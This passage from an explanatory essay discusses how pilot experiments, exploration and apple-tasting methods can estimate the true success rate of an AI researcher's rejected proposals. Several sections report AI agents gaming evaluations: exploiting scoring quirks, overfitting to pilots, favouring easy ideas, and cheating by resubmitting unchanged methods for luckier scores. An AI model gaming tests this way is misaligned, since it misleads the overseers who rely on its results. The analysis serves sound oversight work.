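A pilot can fail an idea that would have worked in full, or pass one that would not. Suppose it detects 70% of real successes and wrongly passes 20% of failures. The 100 rejected proposals in the 200-proposal example, of which 20 would have succeeded, then divide like this:

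| | Would succeed in full | Would fail in full | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the pilot | 14 | 16 | 30 |
| Fails the pilot | 6 | 64 | 70 |
| All | 20 | 80 | 100 |

There are 30 passes but only 20 real successes, and more than half of the passes are mistakes. If the company counted every pass as a success, it would estimate the unfiltered success rate as 80 out of 200, or 40%, when the true rate is 35%.

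The Rogan–Gladen correction for a judge's mistakes works for pilots too. If q is the share of rejected proposals that would succeed in full, the pass rate is 0.70 × q + 0.20 × (1 − q), and so

q = (0.30 − 0.20) / (0.70 − 0.20) = 20%.

This puts the unfiltered success rate back at 35%.

The same correction works for dissent accuracy. Of the 100 disagreements used earlier, 60 had a substitute that failed, and the AI's proposal would have worked in 12 of those. About 18 of the 60 proposals would pass a pilot, again a pass rate of 30%. The correction lowers that rate to 20%, or 12 proposals. Dividing by all 100 disagreements gives the true dissent accuracy of 12%.

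Pilots give a noisier estimate than the same number of full runs. With 100 pilots, the corrected estimate of the unfiltered rate has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, the same as the company would get from running 20 rejected proposals in full. So the 100 pilots are cheaper only if each costs less than a fifth of a full project.

The company also has to know how often its pilots are wrong. It can find out by piloting each approved proposal before the full project and comparing the two results. If pilots wrongly pass 20% of failures, a check against 50 successes and 50 failures could easily put that rate 5 points too high or too low. The company would then estimate q at 11% if it believed the rate was 25%, or at 27% if it believed the rate was 15%.

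Many companies would then run full projects on the 30 ideas that passed. They would find 14 successes, a rate of 47%, close to the approved projects' 50%. But it would be a mistake to add these results to the record, which would then show 64 successes in 130 projects, or 49%. The new projects would seem to confirm the old 50% because the pilots had screened them much as the overseers had screened the others.

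Running some of the proposals that failed the pilot solves this. Suppose the company draws 10 of the 30 passes and 10 of the 70 failures by lottery and runs all 20 in full. Each drawn pass counts as 3 proposals and each drawn failure as 7. The estimate has a standard error of about 3.5 points, slightly lower than with 20 draws and no pilots, and it doesn't require knowing the pilots' error rates.

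### Ideas that work at only one size

Error rates from approved proposals may not apply to rejected ones. Some ideas need scale, so they show no benefit in a small model even though they would help a large one. Others help a small model and do nothing for a large one. If overseers reject an unusual number of either sort, the correction gives the wrong answer:

| Rejected proposals | Passes | Corrected success rate | Estimated unfiltered rate |
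|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots err as often as expected | 30 | 20% | 35% |
| Many good ideas need scale (pilots detect 40% of successes) | 24 | 8% | 29% |
| Many bad ideas work when small (pilots pass 35% of failures) | 42 | 44% | 47% |

The true unfiltered rate is 35% in every row. Pilots make an AI researcher look worse than it is if its rejected ideas tend to work only at large scale, and better than it is if they tend to work only at small scale.

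Either error could affect the proposal to reorder the training text. One overseer rejected it on a hunch that any gain would disappear in a larger model, which a pilot on a small model cannot test. Even if the hunch is right, the idea may pass the pilot, and the company may conclude that the overseer was wrong.

### How well small runs predict large ones

Companies that train language models already use small runs to choose training text, because they cannot afford to train a large model on every candidate. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai et al., 2025) measured how often this leads to the right choice. The researchers trained 1,050 models on 25 collections of text that differed in source, removal of duplicates or quality filtering. The models had between 4 million and 1 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. For every pair of collections, the researchers could check whether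 the one that produced the better small model also produced the better model at 1 billion parameters.

In about 80% of pairs, the collection that did better with models of 150 million parameters also did better with the large model. Each of these pilots took about 2% of the computing of a full run, because the amount of text was reduced in proportion to the model. Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of fitting a curve to results at several small sizes and extending it to the large one. For the same computing, none did better than ranking the collections at a single small size.

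If a company's pilots were right 80% of the time for good and bad ideas alike, 16 of the 20 good rejected proposals and 16 of the 80 bad ones would pass, so half of the passes would be mistakes. The 80% figure may be too optimistic for a company's proposals, because a small change to existing training text is harder to judge than a choice between two very different collections. Separate runs of the same billion-parameter model could differ by as much as 2 percentage points on most tests, which would hide many small gains. Today's leading models are also much larger than 1 billion parameters, so a company usually has to extrapolate further.

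A pilot's accuracy depends a lot on the test. Some science questions gave reliable rankings with a tiny fraction of the computing, but on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the only pilots that did better than guessing were partly trained versions of the largest models. Pilots can be more accurate when researchers record how much probability a model gives to the right answer instead of counting right answers. On five well-known benchmarks, pilots scored this way predicted more than 80% of the large-scale choices with 0.01% of the computing. A company could improve its own pilots in the same way without using more computing.

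A project that Anthropic published in April 2026 is a less encouraging example. Claude agents worked on whether a weak AI model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The measure was the share of a performance gap that a method recovered:

gap recovered = (student's result − teacher's result) / (student's best possible result − teacher's result).

The student's best possible result is what it achieves when it trains on correct answers. According to Anthropic's post on the project, the student had about 4 billion parameters and the teacher half a billion. Two human researchers spent seven days on four of the most promising earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap. After five more days and a total of 800 agent-hours, the agents recovered 97%, for about $18,000. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the agents were nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 that shared a forum, and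 that each had its own vague starting direction.

The agents did extremely well on those small models, but Anthropic says the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The Decoder goes further in its headline, saying the results vanished in production. The comparison with people was also uneven, because 800 hours is far more than two people can work in a week. The human methods might have transferred just as badly, so the project does not show that the agents' lead would have disappeared at full scale.

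One case is not enough to estimate how often pilots mislead, but the way the agents worked is a reason to expect more errors. They kept changing their methods in response to scores on the small models, and a long search like this can find methods that suit the test better than the problem. Anthropic says in a technical account that the agents exploited the scoring in ways it had not anticipated, and that the main difficulty now is designing tests on which agents can improve without overfitting to the test's quirks. A company that measures its pilots' error rate on untuned proposals should therefore expect a higher rate of false passes for ideas that an AI has tuned to the pilot.

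### Research in which every idea runs

If pilot experiments require few enough resources, no proposal has to be rejected. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a system that takes an idea written in ordinary English, writes the code, runs the experiment and returns a score. The researchers tested it on ideas from an AI for two problems: training a small language model faster, and improving GRPO, a method of training by trial and error, for a 1.5-billion-parameter model that solves mathematics problems. After ten rounds of search, the best ideas beat the starting method on both problems, with a training time of 19.7 minutes on the first and an accuracy of 69.4% on the second.

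The system could carry out a large fraction of the ideas. Ideas too complicated for it get no result, just like ideas an overseer rejects. So a success rate from such a system still leaves out some proposals, probably the more ambitious ones.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report a larger project from August 2026. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten known faults of language models, such as deception and agreeing with users who are wrong. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. The agents proposed training methods and applied each one to a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored the result. The researchers collected 1,601 methods.

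Several features kept the project cheap. The researchers had fixed the problem, the model, the budget and the tests in advance, so nobody had to decide afterwards whether a method had worked. The scoring was automatic, and an agent cost roughly $4 an hour to run. Training all 1,601 methods took about 800 chip-hours. The proposal to reorder the training text would take about 100,000 chip-hours, or two weeks on 300 chips. A company with proposals of that size would have to shrink them into pilots before it could copy this design.

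For all ten faults, the selected method still helped on a model 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In another test, Chen and colleagues avoided most of the extrapolation by having agents work directly on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, that model scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released version. These agents could change only the training examples, and the audit covered the same ten faults they were trying to fix.

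Chen and colleagues also tested whether human direction helped. They started 30 runs from ideas by experienced safety researchers and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well. Few companies could make this comparison from an ordinary log, because it requires results for directions that people did not choose. However, the result applies to problems with good tests, and the agents were free to abandon a human idea after giving it a fair try.

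Running everything creates a different bias if the company reports only the best result. On average, the agents' top method beat the best human idea within about six hours. But Chen and colleagues warn that its score is too high because it was the best of roughly 150. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the highest would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the true value. With a standard deviation of 2 points, a worthless method could seem to add 5 points. The remedy is to retest the winner on something that wasn't used to choose it. For each fault, Chen and colleagues hid one benchmark from the agents, and the top method beat the untrained model on all ten.

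### What it costs to learn from approvals

Most companies can't try every idea, so they have to decide how many doubtful ones to approve in order to learn. *Apple tasting* (Long, Helmbold and Littlestone, 2000) gave this problem its name in computer science. A learner sees a series of apples and decides whether to taste or discard each one. Tasting a rotten apple and discarding a good one are both mistakes, but the learner finds out what an apple was like only by tasting it. Similarly, an overseer finds out how good a proposal was only by approving it and seeing it tried.

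The usual measure of a learner's performance is regret, the number of mistakes it makes beyond those of the best fixed rule it could have followed. Someone who never tastes a doubtful apple can repeat the same mistake forever without finding out, but tasting too many means eating a lot of rotten ones.

Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, restate a bound from the original work for cases in which some rule is always right. Take a learning program that, if it saw every answer, would wrongly accept at most M₊ apples and wrongly reject at most M₋ before it learned the rule. Helmbold and his co-authors showed how to convert it into a program that sees only the apples it tastes and makes, on average, at most

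M₊ + 2√(T × M₋)

mistakes over T apples.

To see where the square root comes from, suppose the program tastes each apple it would otherwise discard with probability p. Over T apples, this adds at most p × T mistakes. Each of the M₋ wrong rejections that the program has to learn from happens about 1/p times before a random tasting reveals it, which adds about M₋/p mistakes. The sum is smallest when p = √(M₋/T), where it equals 2√(T × M₋).

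With 200 proposals and M₋ = 2, the company should approve 10% of the proposals it would otherwise reject, and the bound allows 40 mistakes on top of M₊, or one for every five proposals. With 20,000 proposals, it should approve only 1%, and the bound allows 400 mistakes on top of M₊, or one for every fifty. A company that reviews few proposals therefore has to explore at a higher rate, and its bound allows more mistakes per proposal. These are worst-case limits that hold even if an opponent chooses the proposals, so a typical company should do better.

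Research results are noisy, and no rule about proposals is always right. Raman and colleagues show that regret in such cases grows roughly as the square root of the number of apples (here, proposals), provided the set of possible rules is not too complex. The average regret per proposal therefore shrinks over time.

How much a learner has to explore also depends on what it is looking for. If all kinds of apple but one are good, it can taste everything and will make only one mistake before it knows which kind to avoid. If only one kind is good, it may have to eat many rotten apples to find it. With full feedback, where the learner finds out whether each apple is good even if it doesn't taste it, both problems are equally easy. A company whose overseers reject mostly bad ideas has the harder problem, because it must try many bad ideas to find the few good ones they rejected.

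*Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026) studies a learner that chooses which apple to consider next, as an employer chooses which applicant to interview first. This is close to giving an AI researcher a budget for experiments it chooses. If some rule classifies every case correctly, choosing the order can greatly reduce the number of mistakes for some problems. With noisy results, regret still grows at about the square root of the number of cases, so an AI that chooses its own experiments cannot avoid losses from exploring.

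The company need not choose which rejected proposals to try at random if it only wants to make better decisions later. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (2025) proves that, at least when a perfect rule exists, whenever a learner can succeed by choosing at random which items to try, it can also succeed without randomness. Random selection is more useful for measurement, because the company needs known selection probabilities to weight its exploratory results and estimate the unfiltered success rate.

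### Exploring below the bar

The simplest way to explore without a lottery is to approve a few proposals that just missed the bar. At the success rates used earlier for a near-miss lottery, trying 20 near misses produces about 6 successes, while trying 20 of the other rejected proposals produces about 3, so near misses take about half as many trials per success.

Other methods take uncertainty into account. *Efficient Algorithms for Contextual Apple Tasting with Log-Loss* uses confidence bounds, the upper and lower limits on a prediction, to decide when accepting a case is worth the risk. Suppose a company normally approves proposals with at least a 40% chance of success. It predicts 35%, give or take 2 points, for a proposal similar to many it has run, and 30%, give or take 15 points, for one similar to hardly any. A rule that uses the upper end of each range approves the second proposal,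 at 45%, and rejects the first, at 37%, since the company has little left to learn about proposals like the first.

*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) applied such a rule to 88,666 applications to a large American company for jobs in fields such as consulting and data science. The company's recruiters rejected 95% of applicants after reading their résumés, and about 90% of the interviews did not lead to a hire. The researchers built two programs to choose whom to interview. One picked the applicants with the highest predicted chance of a hire. The other picked those with the highest optimistic estimate of that chance, so between two applicants with the same prediction it picked the one whose prediction was less certain.

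| Who chooses the interviews | Share hired after an interview | Black or Hispanic share of interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Human recruiters | 10% | 9.4% |
| Program that picks the best predictions | 32% | 4.2% |
| Program that explores | 27% | 24.3% |

Exploring led to 5 fewer hires per 100 interviews than picking the applicants with the best predictions, but the exploring program still did much better than the recruiters. It also chose far more applicants from groups that were rare in the company's earlier data. When Li and colleagues simulated changes in applicants' quality, exploring programs learned about the changes more effectively.

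Nobody used the programs to invite real applicants. The company's files showed outcomes only for people its recruiters had interviewed, so Li and colleagues faced selective labels themselves. They estimated the 32% and 27% by inverse probability weighting, which assumes that recruiters had no unrecorded information. This assumption is more believable for résumé screening than for research, because the recruiters had never met the applicants and saw largely the same résumé information as the programs. The researchers checked it using the random assignment of applicants to strict and lenient screeners. Applicants picked by strict screeners did no better than those picked by lenient ones, which suggests that the screeners had no useful private information.

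The hiring study is good evidence that a company can explore without losing much when its existing choices are poor. The overseers in the 200-proposal example choose well, so they would lose more by exploring. "Success" in the study meant that the company made an offer and the applicant accepted, not that the applicant did the job well. The 27% applies only to the applicants that the exploring program would have picked, not to everyone the recruiters had rejected.

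### Letting the AI researcher choose its pilots

An AI researcher with an allowance raises the same difficulty. Suppose it can afford 20 pilots and picks 20 of the 100 rejected proposals, half of which would really succeed. Then 7 of the 10 good ideas pass and so do 2 of the 10 bad ones, for a pass rate of 9 out of 20, or 45%. The correction gives

(0.45 − 0.20) / (0.70 − 0.20) = 50%.

The 50% success rate is correct for the 20 ideas the AI picked, but only 20% of all the rejected proposals would succeed. If the company applied the 50% rate to all 100 rejected proposals, it would estimate the unfiltered success rate at 100 out of 200, or 50%. That equals the success rate among approved proposals alone, so the pilots would seem to confirm that rate.

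The company can conclude that about 10 of the 20 would have worked. The other 80 might all have failed or all have succeeded, so the unfiltered rate is somewhere between 30% and 70%. Using a forecaster's predictions to pick the 20 pilots would cause the same problem, but picking them by lottery would not.

Self-chosen pilots measure how well the AI picks when it controls a small budget. If 50% of its picks would succeed, compared with 20% of all its rejected proposals, it can tell which of its rejected ideas deserve another chance. This is useful to a company considering whether to let the AI use 20 projects' worth of chips without review. The result is a poor guide to a larger budget, because the AI would soon use up the proposals it favours most.

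An AI that optimizes its pass rate will also favor easy ideas. It will propose one that is almost certain to improve a benchmark slightly over one that might change how the company trains its models. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* trained a model to propose ideas by rewarding it for good experimental results. The model's average score rose, but its best ideas got no better, because it settled on simple ones. A company that saw only the average would think the AI's research had improved.

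The AI can also shape a proposal to suit the pilot. *Strategic Apple Tasting* (Harris et al., 2023) studies the same problem in lending and hiring, where outcomes are seen only for accepted applicants, and applicants may change what they report to get accepted. An AI researcher might choose the model size or benchmark on which its idea looks best. The company can prevent much of this by designing the pilot itself.

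An AI can also get a bad idea through by piloting it repeatedly. If pilots wrongly pass 20% of failures at random, a bad idea tried five times has a 67% chance of passing at least once. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of the 1,601 cases, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. Counting only the first pilot of each idea removes the advantage of repeating it. Chen and colleagues also made each agent write a short paper describing its method before seeing any results, then froze the text so the agent couldn't change its account later.

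### Dropping a line of research after a failure

An AI researcher with a limited allowance usually drops ideas that start badly and continues with those that start well. This is a sensible way to find good ideas, but it distorts the success rates.

Suppose every line of research succeeds half the time it is tried. The AI tries each line once, then drops it if that try fails or tries it once more if it succeeds.

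| What happens | Chance | Tries | Successes | Success rate of the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First try fails | 50% | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Success, then failure | 25% | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| Two successes | 25% | 2 | 2 | 100% |

The average success rate per line is 0.25 × 50% + 0.25 × 100% = 37.5%, although each try has a 50% chance of success. A line whose first try fails is not tried again, so its average stays at 0%, while a line whose first try succeeds gets another try that may lower its average. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2017) proves more generally that when people collect more data on whatever looks promising, the averages tend to be too low, under conditions that are common in practice. Its example is a medical trial in which doctors test a treatment on more patients if it does well at first. The paper also proposes a method that reduces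 the bias.

Adding up all the tries avoids the problem here because every line is equally good. A hundred lines produce 75 successes in 150 tries, or 50%. Suppose, though, that half of the lines succeed 80% of the time and half succeed 20% of the time, so that the average line still succeeds half the time. The good lines now get more second tries than the bad ones, and a hundred lines produce 84 successes in 150 tries, or 56%, which is too high. Averaging the success rates of the individual lines gives 42%, which is too low. The company can get the right figure by counting only the first try of each line, because every line has exactly one. That gives 50 successes out of 100.

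An AI researcher looks better than it is if it retries a line of research once after a failure but stops after a success. When each try has a 50% chance of success, its average success rate per line is 62.5%. A company that looks only at these averages would therefore rate a persistent AI above one that gives up quickly, even if their ideas were equally good.

Cutting a single run short can also hide a success. The reordering idea puts the hardest documents at the end of the training text, so a pilot that stops halfway trains the model only on the easier half and misses the part that is supposed to help. A fairer pilot would train on a small sample of all the documents, in the proposed order, and run to the end.
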